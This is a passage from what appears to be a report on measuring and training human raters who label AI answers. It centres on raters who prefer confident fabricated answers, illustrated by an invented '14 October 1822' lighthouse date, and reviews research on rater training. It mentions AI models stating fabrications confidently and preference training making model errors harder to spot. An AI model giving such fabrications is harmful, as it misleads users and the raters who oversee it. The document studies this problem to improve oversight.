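| Miss rate | The confident 1822 answer alone, with the question "Is this true, false or can't you tell?" | Any reply except "false" |

The second kind of pair is essential. Without it, a rater could get a perfect result by choosing the less confident answer every time.

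The test writers should first sort the answers by content. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses four labels that would suit this: correct, incorrect, abstain and cannot determine. A hedged answer still counts as an answer under this scheme, so "It may have been 1822" is incorrect, not an abstention. The writers should drop anything labelled "cannot determine", since nobody can say which choice would be right.

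They should also report the results for abstentions and hedged answers separately. A rater who prefers the confident 1822 to the hedged 1822 is choosing between two versions of the same false claim, so the wording probably explains the choice. A rater who prefers the confident 1822 to an abstention may prefer any date to none.

Raters must not be able to spot the false answers by their style alone. If every fabrication in the test has an exact date and a colourful detail, raters will soon learn to reject exact dates and colourful details. Some of the correct answers should be just as specific, for example "Keepers first lit the lamp on 1 February 1811." Most fabrications should be plain statements, as they are in practice. The writers should collect fabrications from the developer's current model where they can, because invented examples may differ from the mistakes it actually makes, and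 training on human preferences can make a model's errors harder to spot.

Nahar and colleagues provide a useful model for checking the items. They produced a correct and a false answer to each question and compared the false one by hand with a reference answer. Two AI models then independently judged whether the false answer conflicted with the correct one. The researchers kept a question only if it passed both checks. They also varied which version each participant saw, so nobody saw both answers to the same question, but every question contributed to the results for both true and false answers.

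The order of the questions also matters. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked a text for errors gave quality scores that were more closely related to those errors. A rater who has just been asked whether the 1822 answer is true will probably be less likely to choose it, so the test would underestimate how often raters reward fabrications in their normal work. Collecting all the preferences first and asking about truth in a later session is better, although a rater may remember choosing an answer and defend it. Giving the truth questions alone to a second group would show whether that had happened.

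Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor substitute for the truth question. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. On some trials, the justification page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, and some gave reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected. They also matched the existing labels for the pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time. A test should therefore repeat some pairs, with the answers' positions reversed, to see how much of a rater's result is chance.

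The question asking raters whether an answer is true needs a "can't tell" option. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that if unsure raters have to give a rating, that rating may not reflect a preference. Forcing raters to choose between true and false could cause the same problem. "Can't tell" still counts as a miss, because the rater has not recognised the fabrication. But the developer should record it separately, since a rater who has doubts may only need a way to check them, while one who believes the answer sees no reason to check.

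Raters should answer the truth question about correct answers too, because someone who marks everything false has a miss rate of zero but can't tell true answers from false ones. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, dealt with this by calculating two kinds of error. If "true" counts as 1, "can't tell" as 0 and "false" as −1, a rater who calls a false answer true has an error of +2, and one who calls a true answer false has an error of −2. Averaging the errors with their signs shows whether a rater is too trusting or too suspicious, and averaging them without signs shows how large the errors are. In an existing set of judgements about political statements, Draws and colleagues found an average signed error of +0.32, so workers were too trusting overall. Workers who were more confident in their judgements tended to make larger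 errors, so a rater's confidence can't replace an answer key.

Finally, raters should take the test with the same instructions, time limits, pay and search tools as in their normal work. With extra time or better search tools, the test would measure how well they can rate rather than how they usually do.

### Separating missed fabrications from tolerated ones

Combining the preferences with the answers about truth shows which failure is responsible for the fabrication-reward rate. Let m be the miss rate, a the share of missed fabrications that raters prefer to honest uncertainty, and b the share of recognised fabrications that they prefer anyway. Then:

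fabrication-reward rate = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Suppose, with invented figures, that raters miss 70 per cent of fabrications. They choose the fabrication 85 per cent of the time when they miss it and 20 per cent of the time when they catch it. The rate is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.595 + 0.06, or 65.5 per cent. Several kinds of training could reduce it:

| What the training changes | Miss rate | Choose it when missed | Choose it when caught | Fabrication-reward rate |
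|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 85% | 20% | 65.5% |
| Raters learn the standard | 70% | 85% | 5% | 61% |
| Raters detect more fabrications | 30% | 85% | 20% | 39.5% |
| Raters do both | 30% | 85% | 5% | 29% |
| Raters distrust whatever they cannot check | 70% | 55% | 20% | 44.5% |

Learning the standard has little effect here because it changes only the choices raters make after recognising a fabrication, and they recognise only 30 per cent of fabrications. Better detection has a much larger effect. In the table, each kind of training changes one number and leaves the others alone, which may not hold in practice. For instance, the fabrications raters still miss after training are likely to be the most convincing.

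General distrust appears to work well, reducing the rate by 21 percentage points, but it has a serious drawback. Raters who cannot tell a fabrication from a correct answer will presumably treat the two alike. If so, the training would increase how often they prefer an abstention to a correct answer they cannot check, from 15 to 45 per cent of the time.

In a test with equal numbers of fabrications and correct answers of this kind, raters would choose correctly about 55 per cent of the time, down from about 60. Distrust would make these raters more accurate only if fabrications made up more than about 59 per cent of the pairs. A developer who measured only the fabrication-reward rate would mistake this distrust for a success. A developer whose correct answers were all easy to check would make the same mistake, because raters would have no reason to distrust those answers.

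The value of teaching the standard depends heavily on how often raters choose fabrications they have recognised. The example assumes 20 per cent, but participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* did so about 70 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, the initial fabrication-reward rate would be 80.5 per cent. Teaching the standard would still lower it to 61 per cent, a fall of 19.5 points instead of 4.5. A developer cannot know which case applies without testing its own raters. It should not borrow the 70 per cent figure, which comes from members of the public who were not told to put truth first.

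Separating the two failures also makes it easier to tell whether training has worked. A developer comparing trained with untrained raters would need about 1,800 judgements from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 65.5 to 61 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. If it looked only at the fabrications that raters recognised, where the fall is from 20 to 5 per cent, it would need about 72 judgements from each group. That would take about 240 test pairs per group, because raters recognise 30 per cent of fabrications. Both estimates assume that judgements are independent. A real test would need more, because judgements by the same person or about the same question tend to be alike.

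## Choosing the kind of rater training

A developer that knows how often its raters reward fabrications, and whether they recognise them, still has to decide what to teach. The obvious option, warning raters that confident answers can be wrong, resembles a kind of training that has a weaker record than others in decades of tests by organizational psychologists. Most of those tests asked people to rate managers or teachers.

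### Four kinds of training

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) sorts the research into four kinds of training. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical version of each for the Bell Rock answers.

| Kind of training | What the trainer does | Possible version for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error training | Describes common faults in ratings and tells raters to avoid them | "Raters choose confident answers too often. Don't let the tone sway you." |
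| Performance dimension training | Explains the separate qualities that raters will judge | Defines truthfulness, support and clarity before raters see any answers |
| Frame-of-reference training | Explains the qualities, shows what good and poor examples look like, and corrects raters as they practise | Teaches the ranking of the five answers, then explains the right choice in each practice pair |
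| Behavioural observation training | Teaches raters to notice and remember what happened before they judge it | Has raters pick out every factual claim before they choose an answer |

Error training, the earliest kind, usually targets halo, leniency (marking everyone too high), central tendency (crowding marks into the middle of the scale) and contrast (judging one person against the last one rated). In a workshop that later researchers often copied, Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975) had managers rate people on video and then discuss the errors in their own ratings. The workshop sharply reduced those errors.

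Researchers rarely checked their assumption that raters with fewer faults would also be more accurate. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that only three studies of error training published before 1981 measured accuracy, and none found an improvement. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found that the average correlation between measures of these faults and measures of accuracy was 0.05, which is close to zero.

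One reason is that trainers identify halo and leniency from the pattern of a rater's marks, and a suspicious pattern may be correct. Some managers are good at everything. Employers try to hire capable people and let the others go, so a page of high marks may be accurate. Similarly, a rater who nearly always chooses the more confident answer may be labelling questions that the model can answer.

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981. It uses examples to teach all raters the same standard. Performance dimension training also explains the qualities being rated, but it omits the worked examples of each level. It can still change how people think about the job. In *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes*, Cotten (2004) found that trained people changed their prototypes, or mental models of a performer, more than untrained people did.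 But in an experiment by Athey and McIntyre (1987), which Stamoulis reviews, frame-of-reference training brought ratings closer to the true scores than information about the qualities alone did.

### What "more accurate" means

The apparent success of a course can depend on how researchers measure accuracy. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided a rater's error into four parts, which many later studies report separately. In this example with invented scores, a rater believes the story about the winter storms and scores two of the Bell Rock answers from 1 to 7 for truthfulness and fluency.

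| Answer and quality | True score | Rater's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident 1822, truthfulness | 1 | 6 | +5 |
| Confident 1822, fluency | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Abstention, truthfulness | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Abstention, fluency | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Cronbach's method separates the errors as follows:

| Part | What it measures | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Marking everything too high or too low | The four errors average +0.5, so the size is 0.5 |
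| Differential elevation | Misjudging one answer as a whole against another | The average error is +2.5 for the 1822 answer and −1.5 for the abstention. Each is 2 points from the overall +0.5, so the size is 2 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Misjudging one quality against another across all answers | The average error is +1.5 for truthfulness and −0.5 for fluency. Each is 1 point from +0.5, so the size is 1 |
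| Differential accuracy | Misjudging a particular quality of a particular answer | The other parts explain 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 of the +5 error, which leaves 1.5. The other three errors leave the same amount, above or below zero |

A larger number always means a less accurate rater, even for the two parts with "accuracy" in their names. The squares of the four parts (0.25, 4, 1 and 2.25) add up to 7.5, the average squared error, so the parts cover the whole error without overlapping.

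For preference data, differential elevation matters most. If truthfulness and fluency count equally, the abstention should win 12 points to 8. The rater instead gives the 1822 answer 13 points and the abstention 9, and so would choose the fabrication. Elevation doesn't affect the choice, so a course that only corrected raters' excessive generosity could improve their accuracy scores without changing any preference label.

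Many studies use a different measure, *Borman's differential accuracy*. For each quality, the researcher correlates a rater's scores with the true scores across all the people or answers rated, then averages these correlations. Suppose the true scores for truthfulness are 7 for the plain "1811", 4 for the hedged 1822 and 1 for the confident 1822, and a rater gives them 7, 6 and 5. The correlation is 1, even though the rater gave the fabrication a 5 and its true score was 1.

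Stamoulis calls this measure flawed because it ignores the distance between a rating and the true score. That is a serious problem if an employer uses the ratings to award bonuses, but less so for preference labels, because the rater in the example would still choose correctly in every pair. Cronbach's parts can often obscure underlying patterns in accuracy, according to *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a later experimental study. A labelling programme can avoid much of this argument by counting correct choices on keyed pairs, but anyone reading the older research needs to know which measure improved.

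### Warnings compared with a taught standard

Pulakos (1983) compared two kinds of rater training directly in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, a thesis that she turned into a journal article the following year. She randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27. One group took error training, another what she called accuracy training, and a third a mixture of both, while the fourth had no training. Each course lasted about an hour and a half. The students then watched six videos of managers talking to a difficult employee and rated each manager from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as resolving conflict. Fourteen experts had supplied the true scores.

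The two main courses used the same practice videos and rating scales. In error training, the trainer wrote everyone's ratings on a flipchart and looked for faults. If a student had given a manager high marks for everything, the trainer explained the halo effect and asked the group how to avoid it. In accuracy training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, the trainer described the behaviour that would earn each level on each scale. The group then compared its practice ratings with what the manager had done.

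Pulakos based the second course on research into attention. In one series of experiments, people heard different material in each ear and had to respond whenever they heard a letter. They responded to about 80 per cent of the letters in the ear they were attending to and about 23 per cent in the other. She reasoned that error training directs raters' attention to their own marks, when they should be watching the manager.

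Her results, with her transformed correlations converted back to ordinary ones, were:

| Training | Average distance from true score | Correlation with true scores | Spread of marks across qualities | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.95 | +0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 1.30 | +0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 1.18 | −0.03 |

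Accuracy training cut the average distance from the true score by almost a third and removed the leniency. Error training produced a wider spread of marks across qualities, which means less halo, but it did not significantly reduce the distance from the true scores. The accuracy group's marks showed slightly more halo than those of the other students, so a programme that judged its courses by halo would have picked error training, despite its smaller effect on accuracy.

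Error training improved the correlation between ratings and true scores compared with no training, so Pulakos's summary that it had no effect on accuracy is a little too harsh. For preference data, correlation may be the more relevant of the two measures. Accuracy training improved the correlation about twice as much as error training did on the scale she analysed.

Adding error training to accuracy training did not help. The students who had both were significantly less accurate than the accuracy group on the correlation measure, although the difference on the distance measure could have been due to chance. They may have had too much to learn, since the mixed course fitted the main elements of both into the same hour and a half. But several students also said they had spread out their marks to "avoid the errors" when they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. A rater who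 had just been warned about confident answers might similarly choose a hedged answer because they had picked the plainer one six times in a row.

Even accuracy training helped with only three of the five qualities. Pulakos suggested afterwards that these had clearer definitions. A rater can see whether a manager sets dates to discuss an employee's progress. Rapport, one of the two qualities that did not improve, was defined partly as discussing problems "in a warm and supportive manner", which is harder to judge. "Sounds too sure of itself" would be a similarly poor definition for a labelling course. "States an exact date without giving a source" is much clearer, although it is a reason to check the date, not to reject it.

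According to Stamoulis, Bernardin and Pence (1980) had already found that people who took error training gave less accurate ratings than people with no training. Bernardin and Pence thought the training had taught a new *response set*, a habit of giving lower marks and varying them more from one quality to the next, whatever the person being rated had done. Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) also found that university supervisors rated less accurately after error training.

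However, Bernardin and Pence's own alternative did no better than no training. In a 45-minute session, the trainer lectured on the importance of accurate ratings and led a discussion of what good, average and poor performance would look like, but the raters did not practise or receive feedback. Teaching a standard is evidently not always enough, so a course called "frame-of-reference" training may not work.

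### How much frame-of-reference training helps

Across the studies that Woehr and Huffcutt combined, frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations compared with control groups or no training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80 per cent of untrained ones.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. It confirmed that the training works, but found that it improves some measures of accuracy more than others. The largest improvements were in Borman's differential accuracy and in behavioural accuracy, which is how well raters register what the person actually did. This is fairly encouraging for preference data, because Borman's measure is higher when raters get the relative positions right.

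*Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008) shows what such gains look like on each measure. In its experiment, 144 students rated four executives, each playing a manager in a difficult meeting. About half the students had frame-of-reference training, and the rest watched a general video about appraising staff.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
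|---|---|---|
| Elevation (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Differential elevation (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Stereotype accuracy (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Differential accuracy (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with true scores (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.41 |

Trained students did better on all five measures. The largest effects were on elevation, which doesn't affect preference labels, and on Borman's measure, converted back to an ordinary correlation. Error in differential elevation, the component that would most often decide a preference, fell by a third.

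Gorman also tested whether the students had come to share the experts' view of the job. The students judged how similar various behaviours were, and he compared the pattern of their judgements with that of three experts. The trained students' pattern moved closer to the experts' after the course, while the control group's did not change. Students whose pattern was closer to the experts' also tended to rate more accurately. This supports the idea that the course teaches a standard, although the correlation does not establish that the new standard caused the better ratings.

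Some of the trained students' gain may have come from having done the task before. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the parts of a frame-of-reference course, points out that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made improvement easy to show. Gorman's control group, for example, did not rate a practice video. Stamoulis included practice in all three of his conditions (frame-of-reference training, error training and a control course), and frame-of-reference training still improved all of Cronbach's components of accuracy except elevation.

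Stamoulis mainly wanted to know who benefits from the training. Bernardin and Buckley had intended it for people with unusual standards, because they thought others would learn nothing new from it. If they were right, a labelling company could save money by training only the raters who disagree with everyone else. Stamoulis used a questionnaire to identify students with typical and unusual standards, and trained 129 of them. The training did not affect the two groups' accuracy differently. With only about 20 students in each combination of standard and course, he could have missed a modest difference, but the result gives a company no reason to exempt raters who agree with the majority, and in labelling the majority may prefer the fabrication.

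### A 45-minute course, step by step

Gorman's students later became part of a pooled analysis of four experiments, with 471 students at three American universities. Of these, 302 had taken frame-of-reference training and 169 had taken a control course. They worked in groups of three to ten, and all the trainers followed the same written procedure:

1. The trainer tells the group that they will rate candidates on five separate qualities: analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and sensitivity.
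2. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads the definitions and levels aloud.
3. The group discusses behaviour that illustrates each level. In Gorman's version, the trainer explains what separates a 2 from a 4 on a scale that runs from 1 to 5 in 11 steps, and the students match sample behaviours to the right quality.
4. Everyone watches and rates a practice video of someone who does well on some qualities and badly on others.
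5. The trainer writes the ratings on a board, and the group discusses the differences.
6. The trainer reveals the score that the candidate should have received on each quality and explains why.

The students then rated two 15-minute videos, one showing a strong performance and the other a weak one. As they watched, they noted what the manager did and marked each action as positive, negative or neutral.

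Whether the performance was strong or weak explained 54.6 per cent of the variation in the trained students' ratings, but only 33.5 per cent in the control group's. Trained students also disagreed less about how far apart the two managers were, which accounted for 13.0 per cent of the variation in their ratings, against 22.8 per cent in the control group's. The university where the training took place made almost no difference.

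The two groups rated the strong performance similarly, but untrained students rated the weak one higher on five of the six scales (the five qualities and an overall mark). This could mean that untrained people are too generous to poor work and that training corrects this. If so, training might help stop raters from rewarding fabrications.

But a higher rating than a trained student's is not necessarily too high. Two of the videos in Gorman's original experiment have exactly the same expert scores as the pair in the pooled analysis, and appear to be the same recordings. Averaging his figures over the five qualities gives:

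| Performance | Experts | Trained students | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.86 | 2.38 | 2.90 |
| Strong | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Difference | 0.92 | 1.37 | 0.78 |

On average, the untrained students in that experiment rated the weak manager almost exactly right, and the trained students were about half a point too harsh. The trained students also exaggerated the difference between the two managers, which makes performance account for more of the variation in ratings. The rise from 33.5 to 54.6 per cent may therefore partly reflect overcorrection.

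The trained students' marks were much less scattered, and on four of the five qualities a typical trained student was still closer to the experts. The trained students were also closer, on average, for the other weak manager in Gorman's experiment. If one person labels each pair, a course like this could help even if it makes everyone slightly too severe. But if the developer uses a majority vote, the same severity could leave the final labels worse than before, because voting does not cancel errors that raters share.

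The pooled analysis has other limits. It used only one strong and one weak performance, so any difference between the two managers, such as their age or looks, could have affected the result. The raters were undergraduates, most of whom had never rated anyone's work. The untrained students had no practice video, which might itself explain why they gave the weak manager higher marks.

Based on the analysis, the researchers recommended more practice with poor performances. A labelling programme could reasonably include plenty of fabrications in its exercises for the same reason. But given the signs of overcorrection, it should also include many correct answers that are just as detailed and assured, so that raters lose as many points in these exercises for being too severe as for being too gullible.

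### Matching the course to the task

In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) tested whether the best training course depends on the rating task. She had 144 students rate the same kind of videos using one of two forms. On one form, students rated how well the manager had performed on each quality, while on the other they reported how many times the manager had done each of the particular actions listed.

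Some students had frame-of-reference training. Others had observation training, in which they memorised the list of actions, wrote it out from memory and learned to keep a mental count. The trainer did not say which actions were good or bad, so that students would not form a general opinion of the manager. A control group did an unrelated role-playing exercise. The average distances from the true scores were:

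| Training | Judging how well | Counting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Observation | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Control | 1.36 | 0.41 |

The two forms used different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column. Frame-of-reference training worked best for judging quality but did not improve counting. Observation training halved the error in counting and also helped somewhat with judging quality, perhaps because students who remembered what had happened could work out roughly what rating it deserved.

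Labelling involves both kinds of task. Choosing the better of two answers is a judgment of quality, which favours frame-of-reference training. If the developer also asks whether an answer contains a false claim, raters first have to find the claims, which is closer to observation. In the 1822 answer, a rater would need to notice at least three claims: the day, the month and year, and the two delays caused by storms. Observation training might stop raters from approving the whole answer on a general impression.

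Neither of these forms asked students to compare two people directly. Because training helped most when it suited the form, it would be sensible for raters to practise on pairs of answers, using the screen they normally use. Practice marking single answers from 1 to 7 might carry over to pairs, but Pulakos's results give some reason to doubt it.

### From managers on video to answers on a page

None of these experiments involved AI answers, so any lesson for labelling is an inference. The clearest lesson concerns the instruction to "beware of confident answers", which is error training. Raters learn that their choices show a suspicious pattern and that they should change it, but not how to tell a sound answer from an invented one. Judging by Bernardin and Pence's results, raters might just get into the habit of choosing hedged answers. Their fabrication-reward rate would then fall, but their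 needless-hedge rate would rise.

Frame-of-reference training is the better-supported choice. A trainer would teach raters the ranking of the five answers, explain why each one ranks where it does, and correct their choices on practice pairs. Raters would learn both that a plain "1811" beats a hedged "1811" and that an abstention beats a confident "1822". Pulakos's mixed course suggests that adding even a one-minute general warning about confidence at the end could undo some of the benefit, so a developer should test the course with and without it.

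The gains are unlikely to be as large as they were for students rating managers. Everything the students needed to judge was visible in the videos. If a manager failed to state the purpose of a meeting, an attentive viewer could notice, and a trainer could replay the moment and point to it. But raters may not be able to detect a fabrication from the text alone. A false claim such as "Keepers first lit the lamp on 14 October 1822" looks just like a true sentence about another lighthouse, so reading it more closely won't reveal the mistake.

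*Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, a review of 79 studies, found that an average of 37 per cent of the variation in scores came from raters interpreting the scale differently or reacting differently to the same person. This bias was very small when raters recorded something explicit, such as how often an event occurred, and large when they had to draw inferences. Training raters reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

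Some features of an AI answer are explicit in this sense. A rater can see whether it contains a hedge, an exact date or the name of a source, and training should make these observations fairly reliable. Judging whether the date is right is even harder than making the inferences in those studies, because the evidence is outside the answer. Frame-of-reference training should therefore work best on fabrications that raters already recognise but choose anyway.

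## Running the training sessions

Most experiments on frame-of-reference training have tested the whole course at once, so a company cannot use them to judge whether the explanation, the practice or the feedback is worth its raters' paid time. A few researchers have tested the parts separately, and they disagree about the value of practice.

### Explanation, practice and feedback

In *Rater training* (2017), McCusker and Hauenstein compared the parts of a frame-of-reference course with a rigorous control group. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Explaining the standard made raters agree with one another more, but it did not make them more accurate than the control group.

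The gains from frame-of-reference training in the meta-analyses may come more from practice and feedback than from the explanation. If so, a company could get them more cheaply by having raters label pairs with known right answers and then showing them those answers. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a thesis from 2000, offers some support. One group in its experiment received numerical feedback on their accuracy without a lecture and seems to have improved on some types of accuracy. The thesis extended earlier research by Hauenstein, so it is not an entirely independent check.

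An explanation that raises agreement but not accuracy could even make the final labels worse. Suppose three raters each choose correctly in 70 per cent of keyed pairs and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 58 per cent of the time, and their majority vote is right about 78 per cent of the time. If an explanation led all three to make identical choices, with 70 per cent still correct, they would always agree, but their majority vote would be right only 70 per cent of the time. A developer that judged the course by agreement would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

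An experiment for the US Air Force led to nearly the opposite conclusion about practice. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy*, randomly assigned 99 students to nine groups of 11. Some students had frame-of-reference training, some had only basic instructions on using the forms, and others had "cognitive modelling", which added an expert who described his reasoning aloud and asked students to describe theirs. Within each kind of training, groups rated zero, one or three practice videos. The next day, everyone rated seven videos of a store manager giving feedback to a new department head.

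| Training | Time without practice videos | Average leniency, on a 5-point scale | Error in comparing managers | Noticing what managers did (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 30 minutes | +0.43 | 0.34 | 1.17 |
| Frame-of-reference | 3½ hours | +0.18 | 0.27 | 1.18 |
| Cognitive modelling | About 4 hours | +0.20 | 0.24 | 1.37 |

Both courses cut leniency by more than half, but leniency does not affect which answer a rater prefers. The error in comparing managers is more relevant to preference labels, and it fell by only about a fifth to a third, as calculated here from each group's average ratings.

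Practice did not significantly improve the ratings. Students with no practice videos were too lenient by 0.19 points on average, compared with 0.31 for those who had one or three, but this difference could be due to chance.

Several features of the experiment may explain why its result differs from McCusker and Hauenstein's. Students who had only basic instructions received no feedback on their practice ratings. Trained students who had no practice videos still discussed the correct scores for a demonstration video, and may have learned much of what they needed from it. The sessions were also long, with three practice videos extending the frame-of-reference course from three and a half hours to more than five. Cesare and Dickinson suspected they had overloaded the students with detailed feedback, which covered the experts' scores, a checklist of actions, and a reason and video replay for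 each action.

Practice helped students distinguish actions that occurred from ones that did not. Their score on d′, a measure of this ability on which zero means guesswork, was 1.36 after three practice videos and 1.14 after one. Hearing an expert think aloud produced a similar gain. These gains are modest, equivalent to being right about 75 per cent of the time instead of 72 for an observer equally willing to answer yes or no.

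The two experiments are consistent with a course of short explanation, plenty of practice and brief feedback. A trainer could also think aloud for a few minutes, since raters have to notice the claims in an answer before they can check them. Cesare and Dickinson thought that thinking aloud would work better if the expert paused the video at each important moment. In the Bell Rock answer, a trainer could stop after "14 October 1822", say that the date is worth checking, and look it up while the raters watch.

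The explanation is still useful when the standard is unfamiliar. In the Air Force experiment, students rated the managers' sensitivity more accurately than the managers' problem analysis, perhaps because the students already agreed on what "sensitivity" meant. Similarly, few raters need to hear that a true date is better than a false one. But they cannot be expected to guess that a developer ranks "I don't know" above a hedged "1822", and telling them takes less time than letting them work it out from feedback.

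### Group sessions and self-paced courses

Labelling companies often employ people in many places, so it matters whether raters can train alone. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, randomly assigned 66 experienced raters of school essays in the US state of Georgia to group or self-paced training. Thirty finished the group course and 32 finished the self-paced one.

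Both courses used the same material. For each of four qualities, such as organisation and style, raters studied 18 essays with notes explaining the scores, then scored ten practice essays and read a note after each. In the group course, they discussed the essays with a trainer and up to ten colleagues. In the self-paced course, each rater met one-on-one with the trainer twice. Everyone then scored the same 50 essays.

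Raczynski chose the essays carefully. Four experts independently scored about 175, and he used only those on which at least three gave the same score. He counted a rater as accurate only when their score matched the experts' exactly. Converting his results for three of the qualities from log-odds to percentages gives:

| Quality | Self-paced, experts unanimous | Group, experts unanimous | Self-paced, one expert a point away | Group, one expert a point away |
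|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 79% | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Organisation | 80% | 83% | 69% | 66% |
| Style | 77% | 79% | 65% | 65% |

Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, although Raczynski had expected discussion to help, especially with difficult essays. The only significant difference was that group-trained raters lost more accuracy on essays whose organisation the experts had disagreed about. He tested several essay qualities, so this difference could have arisen by chance.

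The study does not show that either course improved accuracy, because every rater had training. Raczynski also calculated that it had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between the courses and a 66 per cent chance of detecting a medium one. Still, a company has little reason to pay for group sessions if it can offer self-paced practice with access to a trainer.

The gap between unanimous and disputed essays is larger than any difference between the courses. A labelling programme should therefore record how much its experts agreed on each keyed pair before they settled the answer. If a test contains more disputed pairs than the practice set, raters will appear to have got worse.

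Earlier comparisons also slightly favour self-paced training, but their evidence is weaker. In *Re-training writing raters online*, Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007) retrained raters for a university English test, either online or face to face. Both methods brought raters closer together in severity, and online training may have worked slightly better. As Raczynski points out, each group had only eight raters, the researchers did not assign them at random, and they had no expert scores. The result therefore concerns agreement, which McCusker and Hauenstein found can rise without accuracy. Raczynski also describes a study by Wolfe and McVay (2010) in which raters trained online were more accurate than those who trained together, but it did not assign raters at random either.

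*Investigating the Impact of Rater Training on Rater Errors* (Sata and Karakaya, 2022) tested a combination of frame-of-reference training and error training on student teachers in Turkey who were marking English essays. The trained group showed less severity, leniency, central tendency and halo than the control group. This may not contradict Pulakos's finding that adding error training did not help, because she measured accuracy and they measured rating errors, which are a poor guide to accuracy. The study began with 64 raters but analysed only 45, because seven missed the second test and the researchers removed 12 whose first ratings did not fit the statistical model. Those 12 may have included some of the raters who most needed training.

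### Learning to ignore an irrelevant cue

None of these essay studies tested whether raters can learn to disregard a factor that should not affect their judgement. A study of spoken English, *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (Kang, Rubin and Kermad, 2019), comes closer. In it, 82 untrained people rated 112 recordings from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The raters' own backgrounds and attitudes partly explained about 20 per cent of the variation in their scores. The strongest predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker, which has nothing to do with how well a candidate speaks.

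The researchers then gave brief online training to some of the most severe and most lenient raters. The training "dramatically reduced" the influence of background and attitudes, at least in the short run. This is the nearest parallel to teaching raters to look past a confident tone, because in both cases the rater reacts to something other than the quality they are supposed to judge. The result also suggests that a short, cheap course may reduce such reactions.

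The parallel is limited, however, because native and non-native speakers have different backgrounds, which lead them to rate differently. Training can reduce the effect of those backgrounds by increasing agreement between raters. But many raters may share a preference for confident answers, and increasing agreement among them would leave that preference unchanged or strengthen it.

Confidence can also help raters judge accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so a rater who cannot check an answer loses some useful information by ignoring its tone completely. A TOEFL rater loses nothing by ignoring their own birthplace, and the recording contains everything needed to judge it, unlike the 1822 answer.

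Raters chosen because they were unusually severe on one occasion tend to be less severe on the next, with or without training. Similarly, a labelling company that trained only its worst raters would see some improvement even if the training had no effect. It would need an untrained group of equally poor raters to measure the training's effect.

### Why training often fails in medicine

The evidence from medical schools is much less encouraging. A trial published in 2009 tested a rater-training workshop at an American academic medical centre, where senior doctors watch trainees with patients and rate their skills. The workshop included all four kinds of rater training, with lectures, videos and discussion. The researchers randomly assigned 31 doctors to take it immediately or later, and both groups rated videos at the start and again four weeks afterwards.

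The workshop did not improve accuracy or agreement. The reliability of the trained doctors' ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.43 to 0.53 among doctors still waiting for the workshop, though the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Among all 52 doctors who eventually attended, confidence in using the rating form rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 6. Raters surveyed by a labelling company after a similar course might therefore say it had gone well even if their ratings were no better.

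Another hopeful sign was that the reliability of doctors' ratings of real consultations rose from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after. But this comparison had no control group, and the typical measurement error hardly changed.

Rater training has often failed to show a benefit in other medical studies too. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, reviewed 14 studies and found that only four reported a benefit. The ten that did not included all four studies of technical skills, such as suturing. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, another review, describes a trial by Weitz and colleagues (2014) in which 21 doctors rated videos of medical students examining patients. A 90-minute workshop with four practice videos had no measurable effect on accuracy, but trained doctors gave lower marks. The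 equivalent in labelling would be raters who trust answers less but are no better at spotting false ones.

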